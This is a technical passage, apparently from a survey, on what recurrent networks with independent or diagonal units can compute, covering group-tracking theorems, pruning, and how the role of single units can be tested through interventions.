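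If some input shrinks a unit's state towards a fixed value, repeating that input enough times erases every trace of the unit's earlier state. In a finite group, repeating any operation some number of times amounts to doing nothing, so we can choose a number of repetitions that erases the earlier state but leaves the correct answer unchanged. The network must therefore be able to give that answer without this unit. Inputs that make the state grow or drift also make the unit useless, by pushing the state past the threshold.

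The remaining units only rotate their states around some centre. If two inputs rotate the state around different centres, some sequence of them shifts the state by a fixed amount. For example, a half turn around 0 sends $h$ to $-h$, and a half turn around 1 then sends $-h$ to $h + 2$. Repeating the pair moves the state by 2 each time until it passes the threshold. So all inputs must share one centre, and rotations around one centre commute.

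### What each further layer adds

In a stack of layers, the multipliers of an upper layer can depend on the states of the lower ones. Shakerinava and colleagues proved that $k$ diagonal layers can track a group $G$ exactly when it has a subnormal series of length $k$ with Abelian factors,

$$\{e\} = G_0 \triangleleft G_1 \triangleleft \dots \triangleleft G_k = G,$$

where $e$ is the operation that does nothing. The symbol $\triangleleft$ marks a normal subgroup: a smaller group $N$ inside a larger one such that undoing any operation $g$ of the larger group, applying a member of $N$ and then applying $g$ always amounts to some member of $N$. The factor $G_{i+1}/G_i$ is what remains of $G_{i+1}$ when we ignore differences that lie within $G_i$. Each layer tracks one factor.

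Applying $a$, applying $b$, undoing $a$ and then undoing $b$ can change the tracked system. If the first layer has only rotations around a common centre, the four rotations cancel and its state is the same as before, so a higher layer has to record any change. The series has length $k$ when $k$ rounds of this argument account for the whole group.

The theorem assumes that every layer receives the current input and the states of all lower layers, and that it can compute its multipliers from them with any function. A real network has to approximate these functions with its mixing layers.

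### The symmetries of a triangle in two layers

An equilateral triangle has six symmetries: three rotations (by zero, one third or two thirds of a turn) and three reflections. They form the same group as the permutations of three objects, because each symmetry permutes the corners. The three rotations form a normal subgroup and commute with one another. If we ignore the rotation, only parity remains, which is whether the triangle is face up or face down. Both factors, the rotations and parity, are Abelian, so two layers are enough.

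Shakerinava and colleagues build the network explicitly. Write each input as an optional flip ($\alpha = 0$ or $1$) followed by $\beta$ thirds of a turn ($\beta = 0$, $1$ or $2$). The first unit holds a sign $p$ and the second a point $q$ on the unit circle, and both start at 1:

$$p_t = (-1)^{\alpha_t}\,p_{t-1}, \qquad q_t = e^{2\pi i\,p_t\beta_t/3}\,q_{t-1}.$$

The sign changes at each reflection, and the second unit then rotates by thirds of a turn in the direction given by the new sign. The direction has to depend on the sign because rotating the triangle after a reflection has the same effect as rotating it the opposite way before the reflection. So the pair describes the triangle's position as a rotation $q$, followed by a reflection if $p = -1$.

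The table shows one flip and two rotations by a third of a turn, applied in three different orders. The last column gives the position of $q$ in thirds of a turn.

| Order of inputs | Sign after each input | Position of q after each input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| rotate, rotate, flip | +, +, − | 1, 2, 2 |
| rotate, flip, rotate | +, −, − | 1, 1, 0 |
| flip, rotate, rotate | −, −, − | 0, 2, 1 |

The three orders end in three different reflections. A single layer with a common centre would end in the same state each time.

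Each unit is about as simple as a recurrent unit can be, since the first multiplies by 1 or −1 and the second by one of three numbers. But in a recording of the second unit alone, the same input would turn it forwards on some occasions and backwards on others, and its position 0 would mean an unmoved triangle in one case and a reflected one in another. This happens because the product $p_t\beta_t$, which depends on the first unit, sets the second unit's multiplier. The first unit therefore changes the second unit's dynamics as well as what it receives, whereas in S4D and the LRU other units can change only what a unit receives, so its eigenvalue still describes how it fades and rotates.

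This entanglement is one-way, so an analyst can understand the first unit completely from the inputs, and then the second unit given the first. The layers in the general theorem can also be understood one at a time, starting from the bottom.

### A group that no depth can track

Some groups have no such series. The smallest is $A_5$, the group of 60 permutations of five objects that can be made with an even number of swaps. Its only normal subgroups are the trivial one and $A_5$ itself, so its only series has a single step, with a factor of $A_5$, which is not Abelian. No fixed number of diagonal layers can track $A_5$ at finite precision.

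In the triangle group, sequences of doing and undoing $a$ and $b$ produce only rotations, so the first layer can still record the sign. In $A_5$, such sequences can produce every element of the group, so some sequence leads to every state without leaving a trace in the first layer. The same argument then applies to the second layer and every layer above it.

Diagonal networks cannot track $S_5$ either, because it contains $A_5$. They can track $S_4$, but need three layers. Merrill and colleagues (2024) had also argued that diagonal networks cannot track groups like $S_5$, but their argument relied on an unproved conjecture about circuits. The new theorem does not need the conjecture, and gives the exact depth required for every group that diagonal networks can track.

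### What training finds

Shakerinava and colleagues trained one- and two-layer networks on sequences of up to 60 steps and tested them on up to 1,000. They reported the longest sequence length of at least 100 steps at which the best of three runs exceeded 90 per cent accuracy. The main diagonal model was the AUSSM, whose complex multipliers have magnitude 1 and angles computed from the input.

With one layer, it reached length 1,000 on parity, 940 on addition modulo 6 and 240 on addition modulo 60. With two layers, it should also have been able to track the triangle group and $A_4$, the 12 even permutations of four objects. It failed on both, as did a simplified version. A one-layer nonlinear recurrent network reached length 1,000 on both groups.

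Depth helped in one case. A version of Mamba with multipliers between −1 and 1 failed on $C_2 \times C_4$, which combines parity with addition modulo 4, when it had one layer, but reached length 360 with two layers. Two such layers can store a number modulo 4 as two binary digits, with the second digit flipping whenever the first one carries.

When Shakerinava and colleagues started the two-layer AUSSM close enough to the triangle solution described above, it learned the task and extrapolated to at least four times the training length. Good weights therefore exist and are stable under training, but ordinary training does not find them. This makes a failed run weak evidence of impossibility. The nonlinear network also failed on $A_5$, although no theorem rules out success there. An analyst therefore cannot expect a trained two-layer network to contain the triangle solution just because the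 architecture permits it.

### The answer depends on the arithmetic

The one-layer theorem is false in exact arithmetic. A counterexample uses one real unit that starts at 0. The two nontrivial rotations of the triangle add 2 and −2 to the unit's state $h$, and the three reflections send $h$ to $1-h$, $3-h$ and $5-h$. The remainder of $h$ after division by 6 always identifies the triangle's position. Every multiplier is 1 or −1, so a single diagonal unit tracks a non-Abelian group.

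The proof does not apply to this unit because the unit's state can grow without limit. Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers represent every integer up to about 16.8 million exactly, and each step moves the state at most 5 further from zero, so the unit works for more than three million steps. However, the readout has to separate six interleaved sets of integers over the whole range, which becomes harder as the sequence gets longer. As in the universality theorem, the recurrence stores a record and the readout does work that grows with the sequence length.

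Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026), in *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models*, argue that the arithmetic is part of the model and that theorems must specify it. They show that a diagonal network with non-negative multipliers cannot count modulo any even number in floating-point arithmetic, but the same architecture can count modulo every even number when it stores values as unsigned integers. For parity, this is possible because unsigned integers wrap around. With 8 bits, values wrap at 256, so $255 \times 255 = 65{,}025$ is stored as 1, and the positive multiplier 255 behaves like −1.

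Rounding also makes the result depend on how a computer groups its operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, $(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24}$ gives 0, while $(2^{24} - 2^{24}) + 1$ gives 1. Linear recurrences get much of their speed from a parallel scan, which combines time steps in groups instead of one after another. A network that runs as a scan in training and step by step in use may therefore compute two slightly different functions. Nowak and colleagues treat a network as a recurrence only if its order of evaluation is fixed.

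### Nonlinear units that feed back only onto themselves

The theorems about linear layers do not cover nonlinear units such as those of an IndRNN, whose limits were studied earlier. Frasconi et al. (1992), in *Local Feedback Multilayered Networks*, studied networks in which neurons feed back only onto themselves. Frasconi and Gori (1996), in *Computational capabilities of local-feedback recurrent networks acting as finite-state machines*, then proved that for some sets of strings, however many hidden units such a network has, there is a way of sorting the strings into two classes that no choice of weights reproduces. The proof is for hard-threshold units. For smooth units, they argued that any extra power makes the network much less robust.

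Recurrent cascade-correlation is a related design in which training adds self-connected neurons one at a time, and each new neuron takes input from the earlier ones. Kremer, in *Finite State Automata that Recurrent Cascade-Correlation Cannot Represent*, found a large class of finite-state machines that this design cannot represent.

*On The Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades* (Knorozova and Ronca, 2023) studies networks in which each neuron receives its own past state, the external input and the states of earlier neurons, but nothing from later ones. A stack of IndRNN layers has this form. The paper shows that if the activation is tanh or a hard threshold and all self-weights are positive, the regular languages that cascades can recognise are exactly the star-free ones. A regular language is a set of strings that some finite-state machine can recognise, and it is star-free if the machine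 never has to count in cycles. For example, checking whether A has occurred since the last B is star-free, but checking whether the number of As is even is not, because the machine has to count in cycles of two.

The positive half of the proof uses neurons as switches, like the tanh unit with a self-weight of 1.5. States from −1 to −0.577 count as low and those from 0.577 to 1 as high. Under Knorozova and Ronca's conditions, any total input between −0.21 and 0.21 keeps the stored bit, any above 2.16 sets it to high, and any below −2.16 sets it to low, whatever the state was before. By a classical theorem of Krohn and Rhodes, cascades of such switches can carry out every star-free task.

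The impossibility proof extends the earlier result that a tanh unit with a positive self-weight cannot oscillate under constant input. It shows that the unit also settles when its input converges to a constant. If the external input to a cascade of these units stays constant, the first unit therefore settles, then the second, and so on. A parity tracker has to keep alternating under an endless run of ones, so the cascade cannot track parity.

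A negative self-weight lets a neuron alternate, and Knorozova and Ronca show that one such neuron can recognise languages that are not star-free. This still does not seem to be enough for parity. A neuron needs an update that increases with its state to hold a bit and one that decreases to flip it, but the sign of its self-weight fixes which one it has. Knorozova and Ronca conjecture that neurons with negative self-weights cannot implement any true group. Neurons that multiply their state by the input can implement $C_2$, for the same reason that input-dependent multipliers can. With connections in both directions, ordinary tanh neurons can recognise every regular language.

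Knorozova and Ronca's second paper, *On the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades with Identity* (2024), bears more directly on interpretation. They prove that, for tasks in which some input, such as adding zero, never affects the answer, every tanh neuron in a positive-weight cascade can be replaced with a three-state machine. Ten neurons can therefore do no more than a machine with $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ states, and the replacement keeps the network's structure, neuron by neuron. No comparable guarantee exists for the linear units above. Each three-state machine still reads the states of the earlier ones, so its role may depend on theirs.

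The result does not hold for ReLU. A ReLU unit with a self-weight of 1 can add up positive integers indefinitely, which no finite machine can do.

### Connecting units within blocks

If independence causes the limits, the obvious remedy is to make the units less independent. *Improved State Mixing in Higher-order and Block Diagonal Linear Recurrent Networks* (Dubinin, Orvieto and Effenberger, 2026) compares two ways of extending an LRU with input-dependent transitions. The block-diagonal LRU divides the units into blocks of $m$, and each unit receives the past states of all the others in its block. The higher-order LRU keeps the units separate, but each unit's update uses its own last $m$ states. Both scale the weights so that a unit's state never exceeds the largest input.

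The networks had to output the running product of a sequence of permutations. The table compares their accuracy with that of the LSTM, a widely used dense nonlinear network, when trained on the larger sets of 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 sequences.

| Model | S3 | S4 | S5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagonal (block size 1) | 0.563 | 0.343 | 0.215 |
| Block size 2 | 1.000 | 0.699 | 0.338 |
| Block size 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.484 |
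| Block size 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.882 |
| Block size 5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Higher-order, 5 past states | 0.622 | 0.448 | 0.377 |
| LSTM | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Giving each unit a longer memory of its own past hardly helps, even though the higher-order LRU has the negative and complex eigenvalues that the diagonal tasks require. Letting units interact does help. With only 250 training sequences for $S_3$, blocks of three units still scored perfectly, while the LSTM scored 0.316.

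Using blocks adds a moderate amount of computation. Combining two time steps in a parallel scan takes $m^3$ operations per $m \times m$ block, but at a fixed number of parameters, a training step on sequences of length 4,096 rose from 4.0 milliseconds to 4.5 with blocks of four and 6.4 with blocks of eight. Modelling ordinary text seems to require little of this ability. In language models with 210 million parameters, blocks of two lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 20.7 to 19.8, while blocks of eight lowered it only to 20.5.

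The smallest part an analyst can study separately is now a block. A block of five units has a matrix of 25 weights that changes with every input, and one unit's history can't be interpreted without the other four. The block may still be easy to interpret as a whole, because a 5 × 5 matrix can permute five objects by moving five stored values between five places. If training finds such matrices, the connected block is a more transparent tracker than any arrangement of independent units, since no such arrangement of fixed depth can track $S_5$.

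### Repeating a diagonal layer until it becomes dense

Movahedi, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed-Point RNNs*, obtain a dense recurrence from a diagonal one. Their layer runs over the sequence several times with the same weights. On pass $\ell$ it computes

$$h_t^{\ell} = \Lambda_t h_{t-1}^{\ell} + Q_tB_tx_t + (I-Q_t)\,h_t^{\ell-1},$$

where $x_t$ is the input, $\Lambda_t$ is diagonal and $Q_t$ mixes the units. Within one pass, each unit receives only its own past, and the mixing uses the result of the previous pass. Once the passes stop changing the state, $h_t^{\ell}$ and $h_t^{\ell-1}$ are equal and the equation reduces to

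$$h_t = Q_t^{-1}\Lambda_t h_{t-1} + B_tx_t,$$

a dense recurrence with an input-dependent matrix.

The number of passes controls how far the layer moves from diagonal to dense. Movahedi and colleagues trained versions limited to between 2 and 16 passes on $A_5$ sequences of 16 steps, and more passes let the network generalise to longer sequences. Two-layer Mamba models could not learn the task even at the training length. Movahedi and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on $A_5$ and $S_5$. On modular arithmetic with brackets, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their network scored 0.28, DeltaNet 0.20 and Mamba 0.14, so that task remains mostly unsolved.

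Each pass is in effect another diagonal layer. By the depth theorem, no fixed number of passes should be enough for $A_5$ at every length, so the method depends on continuing until the state converges. The units are independent within a single pass, but the converged state passed to the rest of the network obeys the dense equation. $Q_t$ limits how much the units mix, because it is a product of one, two or four reflections and so differs from the identity in at most that many directions at each step.

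The tested network also computes its mixing and its input and output weights partly from its previous output. This raised accuracy on a copying task from 0.11 to 0.94, but it makes the recurrence nonlinear, and the fixed point may no longer be unique. Before training, parallel and step-by-step evaluation reached different states, but the difference disappeared as training progressed.

### Gates that read the unit's own state

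Zattra, Baggio and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should a Gate Look?*, keep the units separate and give up linearity instead. Each unit has a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its old state the unit replaces with new input. In Mamba-like models the gate depends on the input, but they let it depend on the unit's own previous state, so the same input can have different effects at different times.

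They tested recall rather than group tracking. In the induction-head task, a trigger symbol appears twice, and the network has to return the symbol that followed its first appearance. They proved that one state-gated unit can solve this for any vocabulary and any length in exact arithmetic. The first trigger opens the gate, the next symbol overwrites the state, and the stored value nearly closes the gate again. A single input-gated unit with a stable multiplier and a simple threshold readout fails with only three symbols and five steps.

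In trained networks with 1,024 symbols and sequences of 128 steps, input gates reached 0.53 per cent accuracy, state gates 83.6 per cent, and gates that read both the input and the state 99.6 per cent. Adding a trainable offset to the state gates reduced their accuracy to 32.7 per cent, and results varied widely between runs. When Zattra and colleagues trained without the offset and added it afterwards, accuracy reached 99.4 per cent, so the drop reflects a difficulty in training. On a task that requires copying five symbols and ignoring blanks, input gates did better than state gates (26.7 against 9.0 per cent, both without offsets), and gates that read both the input and the state reached 88.1 per cent.

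This remedy keeps the units independent, so an analyst can still compute one unit's history from the layer's input alone. But the unit has no fixed filter, and even when the whole input sequence is known, its state is no longer a linear function of its starting value. Linear systems tools therefore no longer apply, and the parallel scan no longer works directly. That leaves the kind of one-variable analysis that applies to an IndRNN unit.

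## Interventions on single units

The proofs above concern what a network could compute. To find out what a unit contributes in a trained network, an experimenter can delete the unit or change its state and see how the answer changes.

Diagonal recurrence makes this test cleaner within a layer. In the earlier example, two connected units each keep 0.7 of their own state and receive 0.2 of the other's. An input that the first unit received 10 steps ago still has a weight of about 0.17 in that unit's state. If we delete the second unit, that weight drops to 0.03. If the network then fails, we can't tell whether it needed the deleted unit or the memory that the surviving unit lost. In a diagonal layer, the surviving units go through exactly the same states as before, but units in higher layers still receive different inputs after the deletion.

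### One accumulator in the adding problem

Li and colleagues used this property in the adding problem, the synthetic task that supported their claim of easy interpretation. The network receives a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1, each with a mark that is 1 at two positions and 0 everywhere else, and has to return the sum of the two numbers marked 1. A network that ignores its input does best by always outputting 1, which gives a mean squared error of 0.167, the variance of the sum of two such numbers.

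Their network had two IndRNN layers of 128 ReLU units each, and it learned the task even with 5,000 steps. They plotted the activations of all the units for one random input of that length. In the first layer, the strong responses came at the two marked positions. In the second layer, one unit accumulated its input and held the result to the end, while the others mostly preserved their own state or had only a short memory.

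Li and colleagues conjectured that the second layer needed only the accumulating unit. To test this, they kept the trained first layer, reduced the second layer to that unit with its trained weights, and replaced the output layer with one weight and one offset. They retrained only these two numbers, and the network still solved the task at 5,000 steps.

The two retrained numbers can only rescale and shift the unit's final state. They can't store anything or select the marked inputs, so the final state must already have been close to a linear function of the sum. Training and testing also used freshly generated sequences, so this result, unlike the descriptions of the first layer and the other 127 units, doesn't depend on the one input in the plots.

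### What the adding experiment leaves open

A sum is an especially favourable target for a single recurrent unit. If $x_t$ is the number and $m_t$ the mark at step $t$, two units are enough for the whole task:

$$a_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_t + m_t - 1), \qquad s_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(s_{t-1} + a_t).$$

The first unit has a recurrent weight of 0. It outputs $x_t$ at a marked position and 0 elsewhere, because $x_t - 1$ is negative at unmarked positions. The second unit has a recurrent weight of 1 and sums its inputs. A task in which one stored quantity changes how the network must update another, such as tracking a triangle's position, would not reduce to one unit in this way.

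In this hand-built solution, the difficult step is selecting the marked numbers, which needs no memory. Li and colleagues did not explain how their trained first layer makes the selection. The unit they kept adds up whatever it receives from 128 first-layer units through 128 trained input weights, so "adds up the marked numbers" describes the first layer and those weights as much as the unit.

Li and colleagues also did not run a matched test in a dense network. They wrote that keeping one unit and removing the others "is not possible for the traditional RNN models", but they could have tried it on shorter sequences, since a dense ReLU network and an LSTM both learned the task at 100 steps. Units in a dense network can depend on one another but do not have to. Training might produce a dense network in which one unit has a self-weight near 1 and only weak connections from the rest, and that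 unit could pass the same test.

Finally, the experiment shows that the unit is sufficient after retraining, but not that the original network relied on it alone. If two units both held the sum and the output layer averaged them, keeping either one and retraining the output would succeed, and so would deleting either one. Li and colleagues did not report the reverse test of deleting the accumulating unit and keeping the other 127.

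### ParaRNN: small groups instead of single units

Cai and colleagues apply the same idea to small groups of units. A layer of their network, ParaRNN, runs $K$ small recurrent networks side by side and then combines them with a matrix:

$$h_t^{(k)} = \sigma\big(U^{(k)}h_{t-1}^{(k)} + W^{(k)}x_t + b^{(k)}\big), \qquad h_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K} F^{(k)}h_t^{(k)}.$$

Here $F^{(k)}$ contains the columns of the aggregation matrix that belong to group $k$. Deleting a group removes one term from the sum and leaves the others unchanged. The paper bases its claim to interpretability on this additive form. A deep ParaRNN aggregates only once, after the last recurrent layer, and the input weights of each intermediate layer mix the groups before that. Some of the tested versions aggregate with a feedforward network that has its own activation function, so the result is no longer a sum of the groups' contributions.

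Cai and colleagues describe a group's dynamics using "recurrence features", which follow from the eigenvalues of its recurrent matrix. A real eigenvalue gives a type R feature, which is an exponential decay, and a conjugate pair gives a type C feature, which is a damped wave. The number after the letter is the eigenvalue's multiplicity, so a group of two units can have two R-1 features, one R-2 feature or one C-1 feature. These descriptions are exact for linear groups. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that with tanh or ReLU, the activation function may preserve the decay, speed up forgetting or erase the memory, depending on the data.

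#### How large the groups need to be

To find out how much interaction a layer needs, Cai and colleagues generated 50,000 samples with a randomly weighted dense tanh network of 128 units. Each sample paired an input sequence of 128 steps with ten noisy outputs. They trained single ParaRNN layers to predict the outputs, each with 128 units split into groups of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128. Averaged over 25 replicates, the test error fell sharply from group size 1 to group size 2 and changed little after that.

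The spread across replicates weakens this result. The standard deviation of the test error was 101 for groups of one and 1.53 for groups of two. With 25 replicates, a single run with an error about 505 above the rest would produce a standard deviation of 101 and raise the average by about 20. Cai and colleagues suggest that some runs with independent units did extremely badly, possibly because such units cannot represent periodic patterns. The sharp drop may therefore reflect how often training fails more than how well a typical network of independent units performs. The median test error would help to separate these effects.

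The result also applies only to real units, because each complex unit in S4D or the LRU is already the kind of pair that did better in the experiment.

Cai and colleagues compared ParaRNN, using groups of two, with a dense network of the same total size on standard benchmarks. They also split the recurrent matrices of two gated networks, the LSTM and the GRU, in the same way. The table gives accuracies in per cent. The EigenWorms task is to classify worms from recordings of their movement.

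| Network | MNIST digits, pixels in a fixed random order | CIFAR-10 images, pixel by pixel | EigenWorms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense RNN | 90.31 | 31.80 | 43.33 |
| ParaRNN | 93.93 | 36.37 | 43.59 |
| Dense LSTM | 94.20 | 66.35 | 42.82 |
| LSTM in groups of two | 94.10 | 66.40 | 43.59 |
| Dense GRU | 94.44 | 70.61 | 42.82 |
| GRU in groups of two | 94.67 | 70.06 | 43.33 |

Splitting the recurrence did not hurt performance. On the two image tasks, it improved the plain network by about 4 points but the gated networks by almost nothing. Cai and colleagues caution that the extra aggregation step may have aided learning, so the plain network's gain may not come from the groups. A comparison with an ordinary RNN that had the same aggregation layer would have settled this.

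All of these experiments change the architecture and then train a new network. They show that a network can work without most recurrent connections, but not what any group does. Finding that out would require deleting or altering groups after training, which the additive form makes easy.

### Deleting units from trained linear layers

Engineers who want smaller and faster models have deleted units from trained diagonal layers on a large scale. Gwak, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Adaptive State Pruning for Deep State Space Models*, scored each unit by the greatest factor by which it can amplify an input of any frequency,

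$$\frac{\|C_i\|\,\|B_i\|}{1-|\lambda_i|},$$

where $B_i$ holds the unit's input weights and $C_i$ its output weights. They deleted the units with the lowest scores and did not retrain. In S5, the design of Smith and colleagues in which each unit receives all channels, they removed 33 per cent of the units on average and lost 0.52 percentage points of accuracy. In models such as S4D, with separate units for each channel, they removed 26.25 per cent and lost 0.32 points.

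Padhy, Camacho and Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *AIRE-Prune*, replaced the worst case with a total. They send a single impulse through the unit and add up the squares of its response over all later steps, which gives

$$E_i = \|C_i\|^2\|B_i\|^2\sum_{\ell\ge0}|\lambda_i|^{2\ell} = \frac{\|C_i\|^2\|B_i\|^2}{1-|\lambda_i|^2}.$$

The two scores differ greatly in how much they emphasise slow units. With equal weights, a unit with magnitude 0.99 has 2,500 times the squared first score of a unit with magnitude 0.5, but only about 38 times the $E_i$. This is because a slow unit can respond very strongly to an input that matches its frequency, but most inputs don't match it closely.

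The table compares the two methods on S5 models for the Long Range Arena. It gives the share of units removed and the accuracy afterwards, both in per cent.

| Task | Accuracy with all units | Removed by Gwak and colleagues | Accuracy | Removed by Padhy and colleagues | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ListOps | 61.48 | 0 | 61.48 | 20 | 61.48 |
| Text classification | 88.88 | 60 | 88.52 | 80 | 88.24 |
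| Document matching | 91.20 | 50 | 90.42 | 50 | 90.11 |
| Images, pixel by pixel | 87.30 | 30 | 86.34 | 65 | 87.30 |
| Pathfinder | 95.15 | 30 | 94.45 | 80 | 95.15 |
| Pathfinder, long version | 98.41 | 30 | 97.95 | 70 | 98.41 |

Padhy and colleagues removed 60.8 per cent of the units on average and lost 0.29 points of accuracy. On four tasks, accuracy was unchanged to two decimal places. Their method could remove entire recurrent layers on both versions of Pathfinder, but on ListOps every layer contributed and accuracy soon fell. On document matching, where both methods removed half the units, pruning with the newer score lost slightly more accuracy than pruning with the older one.

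Padhy and colleagues removed 90 per cent of the units in S4D on text classification, with a loss of 0.57 points, and 40 per cent on images, with a loss of 0.70 points.

How many units can be removed depends heavily on which ones are chosen. Both methods rescale the scores within each layer before comparing units across layers. When Gwak and colleagues skipped this step and removed the 30 per cent of units with the lowest raw scores, Pathfinder accuracy fell from 95.15 to 57.20 per cent, not far above guessing. With rescaling, accuracy was 94.45 per cent after the same share of units was removed.

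#### When single scores mislead

Scores for single units don't account for how the units' outputs combine. Gwak and colleagues state that the output energy lost by deleting several units is at most the sum of their squared scores, multiplied by the energy of the input. This is false in general. Deleting two identical units changes the output twice as much as deleting one, so the energy of the change quadruples, but the sum of the squared scores only doubles. Padhy and colleagues say that the units' energies add up only approximately.

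Units that nearly cancel each other are a worse case. The earlier layer with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.91 had the filter $100\cdot0.91^\ell - 100\cdot0.9^\ell$. By the formula for $E_i$, its two units have energies of about 52,600 and 58,200, but the whole filter has an energy of only about 308. Each unit seems indispensable because it cancels most of the other's output. Under a constant input of 1, the layer's output settles at about 111. It would settle at −1,000 without the 0.91 unit and at about 1,111 without the 0.9 unit.

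Removing a combination of units can approximate this layer better than removing a single unit. Balanced truncation, a standard method from control theory, changes coordinates so that the input drives each direction as strongly as that direction affects the output. It then drops the directions with the smallest Hankel singular values. For this layer the values are about 69 and 14. Dropping the weaker direction changes the response at any frequency by at most twice its singular value, or about 27. Deleting either original unit changes the response to constant input by at least 1,000.

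### Are the best reduced coordinates still single units?

*Model order reduction of deep structured state-space models* (Forgione, Mejari and Piga, 2024) compares both approaches on trained LRU networks. The networks had six layers of 100 complex units and predicted how an F-16 vibrates when a shaker pushes on its wing. Forgione and colleagues either deleted a unit or replaced its state with the value it would reach if the current input stayed constant, $B_iu_k/(1-\lambda_i)$. The replacement removes the unit's memory but keeps a direct path from input to output. They also applied both operations to balanced directions.

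The table gives the largest number of units or directions, out of 100 in every layer, that could be removed while keeping the average fit within 1 per cent of the full model's.

| Penalty during training | Units deleted | Units replaced | Balanced directions deleted | Balanced directions replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 | 35 | 28 | 43 |
| On eigenvalue magnitudes | 0 | 91 | 56 | 73 |
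| On Hankel singular values | 18 | 76 | 89 | 91 |

After ordinary training, balanced directions were the better coordinates for both operations. But the gap between 3 and 28 exaggerates their advantage, because Forgione and colleagues chose which units to remove by eigenvalue magnitude and ignored the input and output weights. Using a score like those above, they might have found more units to delete.

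Comparing deletion with replacement helps show what the units do. Without a penalty, 35 units per layer could lose their memory, but only 3 of them could be deleted. Most of the 35 therefore mattered as links from the current input to the output, and hardly at all as memory. With the penalty on eigenvalue magnitudes, 91 units could lose their memory, but deleting just one per layer did too much damage. A recurrent unit with an eigenvalue near zero acts as part of the feedforward network. An experimenter who deleted such a unit and saw the accuracy fall might wrongly conclude that the network had lost a memory.

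With the matching penalty, single units and balanced directions both scored 91. Whether single units are good coordinates for a small model therefore depends partly on training. Both penalties lowered the average fit by about one point. The comparison used only one trained network per setting and one dataset.

Gwak and colleagues acknowledge that balanced truncation approximates better, but reject it because the reduced layer is no longer diagonal. Forgione and colleagues, and also Chahine and colleagues, solve this by diagonalising the smaller layer afterwards. This makes the units independent again, but they are new units, each of which can combine many of the old ones. A description of an old unit's role would therefore not carry over to the reduced network. *Laughing Hyena Distillery* (2023), which applied the method to trained language models, also reports signs of numerical instability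 in some configurations.

Two units of one S4D channel can be merged exactly if they have the same eigenvalue. A single unit then replaces them, with an output weight that accounts for both. In an LRU or S5 layer, the two units must also have proportional input weights or proportional output weights. Otherwise they carry different mixtures of the channels, and one unit cannot hold both.

### What would establish a unit's role

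A claim about a unit's role should predict what happens when someone changes the unit's state. To test the claim that the second-layer unit in the adding problem holds the running sum, an experimenter could pause the network at step 2,500, raise the unit's state by the amount that stands for 0.3, and let the network continue. If the unit's recurrent weight is exactly 1, the answer should rise by 0.3, whatever the input. If the weight is 0.9999, only 78 per cent of the change remains after the other 2,500 steps, so the answer should rise by 0.23. Both predictions follow from the one-unit theory, as long as the ReLU stays active.

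A stricter test copies the unit's state at step 2,500 from a run on one sequence into a run on a second. The network should then output the sum of the marked numbers in the first half of the first sequence and the second half of the second. If it doesn't, other units also carry part of the sum. Testing on sequences with three marks would show whether the unit adds or has learned something that works only for two marks.

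Deletion tests need comparisons. Li and colleagues' result would be stronger if a randomly chosen second-layer unit failed at the task after the same two output numbers were retrained. Testing the network without the accumulating unit would also help, since success would reveal copies of that unit. These tests should first be run without retraining, because retraining can give a unit a role it did not have. If deletion causes a failure, replacing the unit with a memoryless link, as Forgione and colleagues did, shows whether the network needed the unit's memory.

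To show that the unit adds marked numbers, an experimenter also has to test its input. Changing a marked number should change what the unit receives, and changing an unmarked one should not. The experimenter then has to find the first-layer units responsible. Pruning studies show only that many units can be removed with little effect on average benchmark accuracy. This leaves fewer units to explain but does not identify what the remaining units do. A unit that matters only for a few rare inputs could also be removed with little effect on the average.

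An experimenter can run the same tests on a dense network by recording the states of the other units in an undisturbed run, then holding them at those values while changing one unit. This isolates the unit's own contribution but suppresses any effect it normally has through its neighbours. Units in a diagonal layer don't affect one another, so the layer has no such effects. In both kinds of network, a unit can still act through units in other layers, and the experimenter has to decide which of these indirect effects count as part of its role.

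## Observations of trained networks

Deleting or altering units requires a separate experiment for every claim. Reading the trained weights takes less work, and it is easy in S4D because each filter is a fixed list of numbers that an analyst can plot. It is harder to tell how much of a plotted filter was learned from the task.

### The same layer with different neighbours

In *Analysis of Long Range Dependency Understanding in State Space Models*, Ravikumar, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained six small networks to find security flaws in source code. They used 22,734 functions from Chromium and the Debian Linux kernel, 2,240 of which had known vulnerabilities. The networks differed only in the stage between the token embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the tokens) and a simple classifier. In four of the networks, this stage contained a single S4D layer.

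After training, a Fourier transform split each learned filter into waves. The dominant frequency is that of the strongest wave. For example, 0.18 cycles per token means the wave repeats every five or six tokens. The F1 score in the table combines precision and recall, and 100 is perfect.

| What surrounds the S4D layer | Dominant frequency (cycles per token) | Tokens per cycle | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
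| Nothing | 0.18 | 5–6 | 87.02 |
| Convolution within each channel before, channel mixing after | 0.086 | 12 | 87.17 |
| Ordinary convolution before | 0.14 | 7 | 86.22 |
| Memory-replay block before | 0.02 | 50 | 88.03 |

The memory-replay block multiplies the original embeddings, entry by entry, by weighted sums of neighbouring tokens, which a convolution computes. The same kind of recurrent layer learned a filter about nine times slower with this block in front of it than it did alone.

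The convolution may handle neighbouring tokens while the recurrence covers longer spans. But an ordinary convolution should then have had the same effect, and the filter still peaked at 0.14 with one in front. The multiplication may therefore matter, but the difference could also be partly chance, because Ravikumar and colleagues report only one result per design.

The four filters also act on different signals. A slow filter placed after the replay block tracks slow changes in products of embeddings and local sums, so we can't say what it responds to in the code without first explaining the block.

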